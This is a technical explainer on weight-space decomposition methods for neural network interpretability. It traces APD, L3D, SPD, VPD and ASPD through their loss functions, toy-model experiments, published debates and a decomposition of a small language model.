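In a single linear layer, the dot products are exactly the part's contributions to the outputs. For example, the earlier matrix has rows (3, 2) and (6, 2). With the input (1, −3), the split where one part reads along (3, 1) and the other along (0, 1) gives contributions of (0, 0) and (−3, 0), so the attributions are 0 and 2.1. The split by columns gives contributions of (3, 6) and (−6, −6), so the attributions are 4.7 and 6. The attributions correctly show that the first split needs only one part on this input.

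With nonlinear functions, the attribution is only an approximation, and sometimes a bad one. Suppose an attention head gives one position a score of 10 and another a score of 0. The softmax turns these into proportions of about 0.99995 and 0.00005. Based on the gradient, changing the score of 10 to 0 should lower the larger proportion by about 0.0005, but it would actually fall to 0.5. Lee Sharkey, one of the method's designers, described this weakness in episode 41 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025) and said that he and his colleagues were keen to replace gradient attributions.

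APD next ranks the attributions across the batch and keeps the highest, an average of k per input. For each input, it adds up only the parts it kept, runs the network with these weights and compares the output with the original network's. Training then adjusts the kept parts to reduce the difference. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also compared activations inside the network, because the parts might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

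Rank changes in whole steps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. To enforce the simplicity requirement, APD instead raises each singular value of a kept part to a power p of at most 1 and penalises the sum. With p = 1, the two-feature matrix from the SVD example has a penalty of 1.265 + 0.632, or about 1.90. A rank-one matrix whose squared entries have the same total has only one singular value, 1.41, so its penalty is lower.

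The full loss is

L = L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity.

L_faithfulness is the squared difference between θ and the sum of all the parts. L_minimality is the change in output when the network runs on only the kept parts, and L_simplicity is a penalty on the singular values of the kept parts. α and β weight the terms. No term directly tests whether unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, so APD relies on the attributions to identify parts that are safe to remove.

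### Experiments on toy models

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. In the toy model of superposition, they expected one part for each column of W. APD found these parts both with five features in two dimensions and with 40 features in ten. The average cosine similarity between a column and its best-matching part was 0.998 in the smaller model and 0.996 in the larger, but the matching columns were on average only 89 and 94 per cent as long as the originals. The researchers suspected that the simplicity penalty was shrinking them, while small amounts of each column ended up in other parts.

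The next network had to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. For each of its 100 inputs xᵢ, it had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). Each input was zero 99 per cent of the time and otherwise lay between −1 and 1. A fixed random embedding mapped the inputs into a residual stream 1,000 numbers wide. This stream carried the xᵢ term to the output, and one MLP layer had to supply the ReLU term. The network learned the functions only roughly. For an input of 1, one typical output was about 1.6 instead of 2.

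Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 parts for the MLP weights because some parts usually fall out of use during training. It found a part for each of the 100 functions, and each part used largely the same neurons that the original network used for that function. To check that the parts were separate, the researchers repeatedly removed half of them. The output usually barely changed if they kept the parts for the inputs that were present, but the error rose sharply if they removed those too. Sometimes removing a supposedly unrelated part also made the output worse, because that part helped compute a second function.

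The value of k affected how cleanly the functions separated. On average, one input was present at a time. With k at 1.28, APD often had more parts than it needed and spread some functions over several of them. With k at 1, it more often had too few, and more parts implemented two complete functions. Restricting each part to rank one within each layer removed most of this trade-off in a two-layer version of the network.

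Braun and colleagues used that two-layer version, with 25 neurons in each layer, to test whether APD could find mechanisms that span layers. APD found parts that used neurons in both layers for a single function, but more parts combined two functions than in the one-layer network. They also built a two-layer network by hand to compute four wave-like functions, using ten separate neurons for each. In the best results, which they said they had cherry-picked from many runs, most of the weights in each part belonged to one function. Some weights ended up in the wrong part, and some parts contained weights that were zero in the original network.

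Later work cast doubt on what the 100-function network learns. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's surprisingly low error to noise in the residual stream, which mixes the inputs slightly and has the same effect as an unintended extra term in the training targets. The network's advantage over one that computes only 50 of the functions grows with this mixing and disappears without it. APD may still have separated the weights correctly by input, but the experiment is weaker evidence that APD can separate many nonlinear computations that share a few neurons.

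### Cost and sensitivity to settings

APD needed too much memory and computation for anything but toy models. Each part can take as much memory as the whole network, so a thousand full-size parts of the four-block language model, with its 28 million matrix weights, would contain 28 billion numbers. Computing the attributions also takes a separate backward pass for every output, and a language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary. Braun and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, the computation would grow with the square of the number of weights. They expected low-rank parts to reduce this, but Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* describes even later methods as needing vast computation for large models.

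The results also depended heavily on the settings. The researchers weighted the faithfulness, minimality and simplicity terms at 1, 1 and 0.7 for the five-feature model, and at 1, 10 and 20 for the 40-feature model. Decomposing the five-feature model worked only when they computed attributions from the sum of the parts instead of the original network, a change that didn't help elsewhere. Learning rates and batch sizes mattered much less.

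Sharkey told Filan that his team chose k in the toy models by trying different values until the known mechanisms appeared. In an ordinary network, they would have no known mechanisms to check against. Filan suggested that the description length principle should determine the number of parts by itself. Sharkey replied that researchers must first decide how much error to accept and how simple the parts should be, so he expected a range of reasonable trade-offs rather than a single best one. The experiments show that suitable settings exist for these small networks, but not that researchers could find them without already knowing the mechanisms.

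### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

A few months later, *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) dropped the requirement that parts add up to the weights. Its method, L3D, decomposes gradients. For each input, L3D uses the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as a fixed reference. It measures how far the two outputs differ and computes the gradient g of this difference with respect to all the weights. A weight's entry in g is zero if a small change to that weight would not move the output towards or away from the reference.

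For a single linear layer with squared error, the gradient of the error with respect to W is g = 2(Wx − y)xᵀ, where y is the reference output. If only feature 3 is present in x, g is zero everywhere outside the third column of W. Gradients can therefore show which weights an input uses even if nobody has divided up the weights.

L3D learns a set of directions in parameter space so that a few of them can reconstruct each gradient. A matrix V_in turns g into one score per direction. The method keeps the largest tenth of the scores in the batch, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero, a step written as Λ. A second matrix, V_out, then adds up the chosen directions in proportion to their scores. Training minimises the relative error

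‖g − V_out Λ V_in g‖ / ‖g‖.

This method is similar to training a sparse autoencoder on gradients instead of activations, except that each direction must also be low-rank. Chrisman and colleagues applied it to toy models and to single blocks of two existing networks.

| Network | Directions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition, 5 features | 5 | 19% |
| Weighted sums of 10 inputs, 5 hidden units | 10 | 6.4% |
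| Squares of 5 inputs, 4 hidden layers | 5 | 32% |
| Attention block of a children's story model | 100 | 40% |
| Block of an image classifier | 100 | 23% |

In the three toy models in the table, each direction corresponded to one input. In the second, where inputs share weights, the researchers estimated the coefficients of the sums from the directions, and the estimates correlated strongly with the true values (r² = 0.92). Another toy model had 30 inputs in groups of five that always appeared together, and L3D found one direction for each group. The high error for the squares probably came from keeping only a tenth of the scores, since with five directions this allows an average of half a direction per input.

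In the story model, which has about 8 million weights, one direction had its strongest effect after "Thank", where it changed the score of "you". Another affected which name came after "Lily and". Chrisman and colleagues presented their ten favourite directions but considered most of the full set interpretable. A low reconstruction error did not guarantee interpretable directions. The image classifier had a lower error than the story model, but many of its directions were harder to interpret and 40 per cent were never used.

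L3D has practical advantages over APD. Its directions are low-rank and can cover a single block, so it needed little enough compute to try on part of a real transformer. Researchers can also change specific behaviour by adding a small multiple of a direction to the weights. In the network that squares its inputs, this mainly changed the output for the matching input, even when they moved the weights quite far.

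The drawback of L3D is that its directions don't add up to the original weights. L3D is as likely to find a direction as its opposite, and it doesn't determine how much of the network's weights lies along either one. Researchers therefore can't remove one of these parts from the network and check whether the rest still works, as Braun and colleagues did with theirs. L3D is also limited by its use of gradients, which describe only the effects of small changes to the weights. Chrisman and colleagues suspected that gradients work as well as they do because large networks have more weights than they need, and thought that more efficient training might undermine the method.

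### Whether ordinary networks have mechanisms of this kind

APD decomposed only small networks, trained on tasks that the researchers had designed to have separate parts. An ordinary network might not divide this way, because its computations could depend on one another so closely that no sum of simple parts, with only a few needed at a time, would reproduce its behaviour.

Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD depends on an assumption they call parameter linearity, which is that mechanisms add together in parameter space and that a network can do without the unneeded ones. They consider it an empirical question whether networks outside the toy setting satisfy this assumption. As tentative support, they point to theoretical work on how a network could perform many computations in superposition. One such construction, from Apollo Research, packs many small networks into a large one, and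 the number that fit depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count. In constructions like this, the small networks add together in parameter space, and removing the unused ones changes the output only by about as much as the noise that superposition already causes. This shows that a network could be organised in the way APD assumes, but not that training produces such networks.

In the Filan interview, Sharkey said he had not decided whether networks have a true decomposition. He suggested that even when someone designs a network by hand, the designer's account of it may be preferable to an equivalent one only because it is shorter or simpler. On this view, a good explanation is faithful, minimal and simple, and it can be useful even if the network has no uniquely correct parts.

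Some networks may use all their mechanisms on every input. Sharkey thought this might be true of small networks trained only on modular addition, and accepted that APD would then return the whole network as one part. He considered such networks unusual compared with language models, which have to handle many subjects. But a poor choice of inputs could produce the same result. Filan gave the example of a car whose steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever it is moving, so a decomposition based on ordinary driving might treat them as one mechanism. Sharkey agreed that separating mechanisms requires inputs that distinguish them.

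Braun and colleagues propose a new definition of a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. The definition doesn't rely on what people can recognise, and it rules out "cat or car" unless the network has a mechanism for exactly that combination. But it also makes features depend on the inputs, as mechanisms do. In the bit-counting example, the same matrix W had five mechanisms when features rarely occurred together, and was better described as one mechanism when they often did. The number of features would change too, even though the weights stayed the same.

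## Deciding which parts an input uses

APD uses gradients to estimate which parts an input needs, and keeps a preset number of parts, k. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which replaces both with a more direct test. SPD learns to predict how much of each part the network can do without on a given input. It then removes random amounts of the parts and checks whether the output changes.

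The test relies on a network storing far more than it needs for any one input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of a later version of the method gives the example of weights that might encode the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Removing those weights should not harm the model's output on prompts that don't need this fact.

### Subcomponents and causal importance

SPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of C rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

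W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

The researchers choose C in advance, and it can exceed the rank of W. Rank-one parts take much less memory than APD's full-size parts. An MLP input matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one part needs only 3,840 numbers. A set of 3,072 such parts takes about 12 million numbers, while the same number of full-size matrices would take about 7 billion. But a mechanism may need several subcomponents, in one matrix or in several, so someone has to group them afterwards.

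On each input x, every subcomponent has a causal importance g(x) between 0 and 1, which determines how much of it can be removed. At 1 the subcomponent must stay intact, at 0.95 up to 5 per cent of it can be removed, and at 0 any amount can be. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an introductory post on LessWrong, gives the example of part of a query matrix, which is unimportant on any input where no key matches it.

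SPD trains a predictor of importance instead of measuring importance directly. In the 2025 version, each subcomponent has its own network, usually with 16 hidden neurons. This network takes a single number as input, the dot product of the activations with the read direction v, and its output is clipped to between 0 and 1.

SPD then tests the predictions. For each subcomponent it draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and computes a mask

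m = g + (1 − g)r.

The mask multiplies the subcomponent. It is always 1 if the predicted importance g is 1, and can take any value from 0 to 1 if g is 0. Training adjusts both the subcomponents and the predictors to reduce the difference between the masked network's output and the original output. Predicting an importance of 1 for every subcomponent would eliminate this difference, so a penalty on g pushes every importance towards zero.

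The earlier matrix with rows (3, 2) and (6, 2) returns (−3, 0) for the input (1, −3). In the split where one part reads along (3, 1), that part contributes nothing for this input, so masking it by any amount does not change the output. The penalty is then the only pressure on the part's importance, which falls to 0.

In the split by columns, the first column contributes (3, 6) and the second contributes (−6, −6). Suppose the second stays intact and the predictor gives the first an importance of 0.5. If r is 0.4, the mask is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The first column then contributes (2.1, 4.2), and the output is (−3.9, −1.8), with a squared error of 4.05. Averaged over all values of r, the squared error for an importance g is 15(1 − g)². With a penalty of βg added, the total is lowest at g = 1 − β/30. A β of 0.3 gives an importance of 0.99, while a β of 15 gives 0.5 and a poor reconstruction.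 The column split needs two parts on this input and the other split needs one, so the other split has a lower penalty.

The full SPD loss has four terms:

L = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_reconstruction + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance

L_faithfulness works as it does in APD. L_reconstruction measures how much the network's output changes when random masks are applied to every matrix at once. Using so many masks at once makes the training signal noisy, so L_layerwise measures the same change with masks on one matrix at a time. L_importance is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, for some positive power p.

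SPD avoids several of APD's problems. APD trained only the parts it had selected for an input, so a wrong selection was hard to correct. In SPD, even a subcomponent with zero importance usually gets a random mask above zero, so training can still adjust it. SPD's subcomponents already have rank one, so it doesn't need the penalty on singular values that shrank APD's parts. Splitting a needed subcomponent in half also raises SPD's importance penalty from 1 to 2, because both halves are still needed. In a sparse autoencoder with a squared penalty, by contrast, replacing one unit of strength 1 with two identical units of strength ½ cuts the penalty from 1 to ½.

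### Results on toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues applied SPD to the networks that Braun and colleagues had used for APD, and to some harder ones. In the toy models of superposition, SPD found one subcomponent for each column of W. It started with 20 subcomponents in the five-feature model, and 15 of them shrank to almost nothing. The average cosine similarity with the true columns was 1.000 in both models. The average lengths were within about 1 per cent of the originals, so SPD avoided the shrinkage seen with APD. It also recovered the expected mechanisms in the versions with an inserted identity matrix, where APD failed.

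In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, SPD found 100 subcomponents in the MLP input matrix, one for each function, which used almost the same neurons as the original network. It found only 50 in the output matrix, and every input needed most of them, so they appeared to form a single component of rank 50. APD had split the output matrix into 100 parts, one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues think this split was an error caused by a badly chosen k.

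The count of 100 in the input matrix is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had given SPD exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix. In the two-layer version they gave it 400, and it still found 100 components that each computed one function with neurons from both layers. It also decomposed a three-layer network with 102 functions and 51 neurons, whereas APD had worked poorly with more than two layers. However, results for the deeper networks varied with the random starting values. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' effects on neurons were slightly too strong, and the researchers did not understand why. Goodfire's *SPD paper report* adds that many subcomponents in the three-layer network had importances slightly above zero but little influence, so counting every positive value overstates how many parts an input uses.

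SPD still needs a suitable value of β₃. In the 100-function network, a low value let several subcomponents share one function. A high value pushed importances well below 1 and broke the output matrix into roughly one piece per function. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced much of this false splitting to negative masks, which could occur because the 2025 version let importances fall slightly below zero to keep the predictors trainable. The splitting largely disappeared when they prevented negative masks.

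One proposed way to test SPD on a network whose mechanisms are unknown is to insert a known one. For example, researchers could add an identity matrix to a language model and check whether SPD recovers it as a single component.

### Whole maps and exact bases

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced SPD on LessWrong, a reader objected that the faithfulness loss leaves the method almost nothing to find. The reader argued that a weight matrix is a linear map, so if more features pass through it than it has dimensions, SPD can only return the whole map. If the features are few enough to form an exact basis, so that each can be read without interference from the others, SPD would return that basis. The 100-function network seemed to fit this argument, since its input matrix reads 100 features from a residual stream 1,000 numbers wide, and SPD returned its output matrix whole.

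The identity matrix in the five-feature model, whose features form a pentagon, illustrates the problem. A natural part for feature 1 reads and writes along that feature's direction, so it returns the feature in full. But five such parts add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix. Multiplying each by 0.4 corrects the sum, but the part for feature 1 then returns only 40 per cent of the feature, and the other four have to supply the rest. An input with one feature therefore needs all five parts, so the two subcomponents that SPD finds are the better choice.

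One of the researchers replied that a nonlinear function after the matrix usually allows SPD to split it into many subcomponents. For example, the last matrix of the same model, Wᵀ, turns the two hidden numbers into five outputs, and each of its five rows can be a rank-one part. If only feature 1 is present, the ReLU and a sufficiently negative bias set the outputs of the other four rows to zero. Removing any amount of those rows therefore leaves the network's final output unchanged, even though all four contribute to the output of the matrix itself.

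The reader also thought that SPD could not find more subcomponents in a matrix than the larger of its two dimensions. If so, it would fail on an MLP with 200 neurons that handled 500 concepts at once. The researcher saw no reason for such a limit and reported finding far more active subcomponents than that in a matrix from a tiny language model, but this result was very preliminary. None of the toy models in the paper tested for the limit directly.

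The reader and the researcher disagreed about MLP output matrices, which write to the residual stream and so have a direct path to the token scores. The reader wanted SPD to separate the result of each computation and took its failure to do so as a sign that something was wrong. The researcher expected networks that compute in superposition to use the output matrix mostly as one global map, because reading out each result separately would add a lot of noise. The researcher had assumed the opposite in an earlier theoretical construction, until a colleague, Linda Linsefors, pointed out the error. The reader doubted that this noise argument applied to real data, where interference between related features might help the model.

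The reply about nonlinear functions answers the objection for matrices that feed into such functions. The dispute over output matrices is partly about what a decomposition should show, and the toy results don't settle it. The researcher also agreed that the 100-function network was a poorer test than the team had hoped, because its low error was later found to come from noise in the residual stream.

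### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

SPD uses random masks to test many combinations of ablations, which is meant to enforce mechanistic faithfulness. Removing all the unneeded parts at once and checking only that output would be simpler, but it is not enough, as two examples show.

A layer that computes 5(x₁ − x₂) can be split into part A, which adds 5x₁, and part B, which subtracts 5x₂. For the input (1, 1), A adds 5 and B subtracts 5, so the output is 0. Removing both parts also gives 0, so the simpler test would count both as unneeded. But removing only A gives −5, and halving only A gives −2.5, so both parts are important on this input under the stricter requirement. If SPD gave both an importance of 0, its random masks would cause an average squared error of about 4.2, and training would correct the predicted importances.

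The stricter requirement also leads to a better split. The whole layer is a single rank-one matrix with input direction (1, −1). The input (1, 1) is orthogonal to that direction, so it requires no parts if the layer is left whole. It requires two if the layer is split into A and B, so the penalty on importance favours the single part.

Duplicate parts cause the opposite problem, in which a part can be causally important even though the network would still give the right output without it. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this can happen in networks that compensate for damage. If either of two parts is enough to produce the output, the network can lose one but not both. Marking one as important satisfies the requirement, and the penalty discourages marking the second, but the choice between them may be arbitrary. Causal importance therefore identifies one set of parts that is enough to produce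 the output, and there may be others.

The second example is a lookup table, an extreme form of the specialist networks described earlier. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one part for every training input. Each part, used alone, gives the correct output for its own input, and its importance is 1 on that input and 0 on all others. As before, a leftover part, which no input needs, corrects the sum.

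A network with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, illustrates the trick. With three training inputs, three invented parts of 2 each and a leftover part of −4 add up to the original weight. Each input needs only one invented part, and removing all the other parts gives exactly the right answer. But also keeping a second invented part makes the network multiply by 4, and keeping half of the leftover part instead makes it return 0. In a larger network, someone could even invent the parts without looking at the original weights. These parts would reconstruct every training output, but they would not explain how the network produces it or work on new inputs.

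This kind of cheating is also a problem in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues report that they can easily get almost perfect reconstruction by training directly on masks equal to the predicted importances. They leave those masks out of the loss because a good score on them would not show that the parts capture more of the network's computation.

### Joining explanations of single inputs

Removing unneeded parts in any combination also means that any of them can stay. This makes it possible to join explanations of different inputs. Suppose the parts in a set S₁ are enough for input x₁, and those in S₂ are enough for x₂. Any part that is in S₂ but not in S₁ is unneeded on x₁, so keeping it should make no difference there. The same holds for x₂, which gives

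f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂),

where f(x | S) is the network's output on x when it uses only the parts in S. A single network made from both sets can therefore handle both inputs.

The lookup table doesn't have this property, because its parts for two inputs add up to 4, which is wrong for both. In the toy model of superposition, by contrast, the first two columns of W together still work for an input that contains only one of the two features.

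In principle, researchers could explain individual predictions, combine those explanations into an account of a narrow behaviour such as closing brackets, and continue until the account covers the whole model. Small errors could build up as they join more sets of parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness this would require in practice. The property also matters for editing, because removing the parts a model uses for biology should not change its responses to inputs that never needed those parts.

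### Searching for the most damaging masks

Random masks can miss rare but harmful combinations. Suppose an input has 200 unneeded parts, 100 that each raise a score by 0.1 and 100 that each lower it by 0.1. With all of them present, the effects cancel. Random masks typically shift the score by about 0.4. Keeping every part that raises the score and removing every part that lowers it raises the score by 10, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

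When Bushnaq and colleagues tried to apply the earlier approach to language models, they found faults that had not appeared in toy models. Without training against the worst cases, some combinations of masks did more damage than random ones. Their 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for harmful masks during training.

The search uses the same formula, m = g + (1 − g)r, but chooses the values of r, called sources, by gradient ascent. It runs the masked network, calculates how each source affects the difference from the original output, and moves the sources to increase that difference. It clips the sources to the range 0 to 1 and repeats these steps. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted importances to reduce the difference. The search can't change m for a subcomponent with an importance of 1, so one way to reduce the difference is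 to raise the importance of a subcomponent that the predictor had wrongly marked as unneeded.

An unrestricted search would be too strict because it could change the output even if the decomposition were good. In a network that uses superposition, the circuits not in use on an input still add a little noise, much like the 200 small effects above, and the search could find a mask that makes this noise add up. But which parts raise the score and which lower it would usually differ between inputs. If the signs of the effects on a second input were unrelated to those on the first, the mask that shifted the first score by 10 would typically shift the second by only about 0.7.

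Bushnaq and colleagues therefore want the search to find masks that do damage across many inputs. When they evaluate a decomposition, they use the same source for a given subcomponent on every text in a batch, and start each new batch with fresh sources. Sharing sources across the whole dataset would be better still but would take too much computation during training.

Training uses an approximation that takes less computation. Each position in each of the batch's 64 slots has its own sources, which carry over from one batch to the next. Each slot receives new text at every training step, and the search updates the sources only three times before the text changes, so they have little chance to adapt to one text. The researchers admit that this shortcut is not principled. The search might get stuck during training and miss more harmful masks. Evaluation therefore starts with new sources and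 takes more search steps.

### The leftover part and the five losses

SPD's subcomponents add up to the original weights only approximately. VPD makes the sum exact by adding a leftover part Δ to each matrix:

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ)

Δ can have any rank, so it could hide complicated computations. To prevent this, VPD fixes its importance at 0 and includes it in the random and adversarial ablations. A separate penalty keeps its entries small. In the 2026 model, each query matrix is 768 by 768, but VPD used only 512 subcomponents for each. Unless a query matrix has a rank of 512 or less, its subcomponents cannot add up to it exactly, and Δ has to contain the rest.

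The full loss is

L = β₁ L_adversarial + β₂ L_stochastic + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_Δ.

In the table, D(r) is the average KL divergence between the original output and the output with masks made from the sources r. T is the number of token positions in the batch, and N is the number of weights in the decomposed matrices. For each subcomponent c, s_c is the sum of gᵖ over all positions in the batch.

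| Term | Formula | Weight β |
|---|---|---|
| L_adversarial | Largest D(r) that the search finds | 0.5 |
| L_stochastic | Average D(r) over random r | 0.5 |
| L_importance | (1/T) Σ s_c | 0.0002 |
| L_frequency | (1/T) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c) | 0.0001 |
| L_Δ | (1/N) Σ (entries of Δ)² | 10,000,000 |

The first two terms enforce mechanistic faithfulness. The random masks remain useful because they stop training from stalling early and from focusing too much on the worst cases. VPD no longer needs SPD's separate layerwise loss, which required an extra run for every matrix. Instead, it masks a randomly chosen number of matrices at each step, from one to all 24. L_importance keeps the number of needed parts low, and L_frequency adds a slightly steeper penalty for parts that many positions use.

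The power p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, so the penalty falls mainly on large values. At p = 0.4, the same importance adds about 0.40, while an importance of 1 still adds 1. Lowering p therefore brings the penalty closer to a count of the parts in use, which is the goal, but starting with a low p makes training harder.

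VPD also has a much more powerful importance predictor. Each of SPD's small networks received only what its own subcomponent read, but whether a query matters can depend on the keys, and whether a piece of information matters can depend on what later layers do with it. VPD uses a single transformer that receives the inputs to all 24 matrices at every position in the text and predicts all 38,912 importances for each position. By its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it helps to decompose. It also uses later tokens, which the language model doesn't have access to when it makes a prediction. The transformer affects the masked model's computation only by setting the limits on the masks, but finding out which parts a new input uses requires running it or getting the importances some other way.

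Decomposing the model took 400,000 training steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. Applying VPD to another model usually requires adjusting six settings. The most troublesome are the weight of L_importance and the two learning rates, one for the decomposition and one for the adversarial search. If the importance weight is too high, reconstruction fails, and if it is too low, too many parts count as needed. Users don't have to guess k, but they still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list of parts.

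Causal importance also can't separate parts that are always in use together. When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD, one of the researchers told a reader that the method can find important circuits that are active on many tokens, such as two subcomponents that help an attention layer look at the previous token and are active almost everywhere. But if many circuits in one layer were all in use at every position, VPD would have trouble telling them apart. If their use differed at least sometimes, separating them would lower the loss, although the researcher didn't know whether training would separate them in practice.

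### Output of the network or output of the matrix

VPD evaluates a part by its effect on the model's final output. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that this signal is too indirect for larger models because it must pass back through every later layer. Their alternative, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), trains rank-one parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. It also trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, and each of the autoencoder's units switches one part on or off.

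They compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. For each part, they gave a language model four examples that activated that part and one that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For the matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it chose correctly 62 per cent of the time with ASPD's parts and 20 per cent of the time with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. VPD's parts also overlapped much more in the tokens that activated them. Adding the local training signal to VPD improved its results, but they were still worse than ASPD's.

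These results suggest that VPD's training signal may be too weak for a single matrix in a larger model, but they don't show that mechanistic faithfulness is unnecessary. The odd-one-out test measures whether the examples that activate a part have something in common, not whether the model can do without that part on other inputs. ASPD has no loss that makes its parts add up to the original weights or tests them under arbitrary ablations. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's losses for these purposes, but found mixed or negative effects and left them out.

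Bushnaq and colleagues also argue against matching the output of each matrix too closely, because a perfect match would include the noise from superposition, which later layers may remove. When only feature 1 is present in the five-feature model, reproducing the output of Wᵀ takes all five rows, but reproducing the network's final output takes only one.

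## What the components of a small language model show

Most of the networks discussed so far were simple enough that researchers knew in advance which parts a decomposition should find. Researchers do not know this for a language model trained on ordinary text, so they have to infer what each part does from the inputs that need it and the parts it works with. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) moved towards this case by applying SPD to a transformer that solved an artificial task with a known solution, and to GPT-2 small.

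### A copying circuit and two facts

In the original SPD, each importance predictor receives only what its subcomponent reads at one position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", a predictor would have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention layer that lets the predictors use information from other positions.

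In the artificial task, each input has 64 tokens. A special token S appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed the first S. The model has two attention layers, each with one head, and no MLP layers. In the first layer, the token after S attends back to S and picks up the information that it follows S. In the second layer, the final S attends to the token carrying this information, and the head copies that token to the output. Researchers call a head that copies in this way an induction head.

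SPD started with 100 subcomponents for each query, key and value matrix. Five of the six matrices ended up using just one, and these subcomponents were important mainly at the positions the two-step account predicts. The value matrix of the second layer used 11, about five at a time. Christensen and Smith think it needs more than one because it has to convey which of 128 possible tokens to copy, and a single rank-one subcomponent cannot do that.

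In the first step, the key subcomponent matches each token to the position just after it. When the researchers removed the positional information from the query, the attention from the answer token to S fell from 1.0 to 0.09. A method based on SVD, which repeatedly dropped whichever small singular part did the least damage, needed more parts than SPD to match the model's output equally well. SPD preserved the attention pattern less well in the first layer, where the KL divergence from the original was 0.385, than in the second, where it was 0.002. This is probably because training used only the final prediction, which doesn't depend on where most tokens attend in the first layer.

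For GPT-2 small, Christensen and Smith used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, SPD can build a small new circuit out of weights that the two sentences don't use, instead of finding the circuit the model uses. For example, a few parts in the last layer could produce "golf" directly. To discourage this, the researchers replaced only a random selection of layers at each training step and left the others in their original form, so the parts of a new circuit would not always all be present.

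The two sentences needed 96 subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two of them were active only on parts of Bryant's name ("obe" and "Bryant") and one only on "Woods". The researchers edited the original model so that its weights no longer read or wrote along these subcomponents' directions. Removing one athlete's directions sharply lowered the probability of the right sport for that athlete and had little effect on the other sentence. They also checked the edits on 100 other factual sentences. For Bryant, the largest effect came from removing the directions for both names. The edited model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods".

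Christensen and Smith conclude that some facts originate as early as the first MLP layer, whereas earlier research had pointed to the middle layers. But a part that only helps the model recognise the name "Woods" would pass the same tests. Removing it would make "golf" less likely after the name and would not affect prompts without the name. SPD was also applied to only two sentences, which did not require it to separate GPT-2's stored information about an athlete's sport from anything else the model does with his name.

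### Ten thousand parts, two hundred at a time

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a complete language model using the kind of text it had learned from. They trained the 67-million-weight model on part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and applied VPD to all 24 matrices in its four blocks. They did not decompose the embedding matrix.

| Block | Subcomponents offered | In use | Needed per position |
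|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent counts as in use if its average importance is above one in a million, and as needed at a position if its importance there is above zero. About a quarter of the available subcomponents were in use, and a typical position needed 2.1 per cent of those, or 205 in total, which is eight or nine per matrix. Even if all 205 came from the MLP matrices, where each subcomponent has 3,840 numbers, they would contain about 790,000 numbers, less than 3 per cent of the 28 million in the original matrices. Running the model on only the needed subcomponents makes it somewhat less accurate, raising its loss from 2.71 to 2.94.

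The second block's attention layer uses 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents. It therefore uses far fewer subcomponents to determine which positions to attend to than to carry information from those positions. The copying model had the same imbalance on a smaller scale.

Many of these parts respond to a recognisable kind of token. One value subcomponent responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another mostly to words that place something in time, such as "December" and "2002". One output subcomponent responds to the titles and introductions of texts, especially scientific papers. A few seem to depend on position instead of meaning and matter mostly for the first few tokens of a text.

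Here, a subcomponent "responds" to an input x if it has a high causal importance or, in another sense, a high activation, ‖u‖(v·x). The activation measures how strongly the subcomponent reads from x, scaled by the length of its write direction. It can be high while the importance is zero, for example if later layers don't use what the subcomponent writes.

### Comparison with transcoders

A decomposition is more useful if it reproduces the model equally well with fewer parts. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. The ordinary kind is per-layer, with a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit reads at one layer but can write to several. Both kinds kept only the strongest activations in each batch, an average of k per input, much as APD did with its parts. The researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how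 much the model's loss rose.

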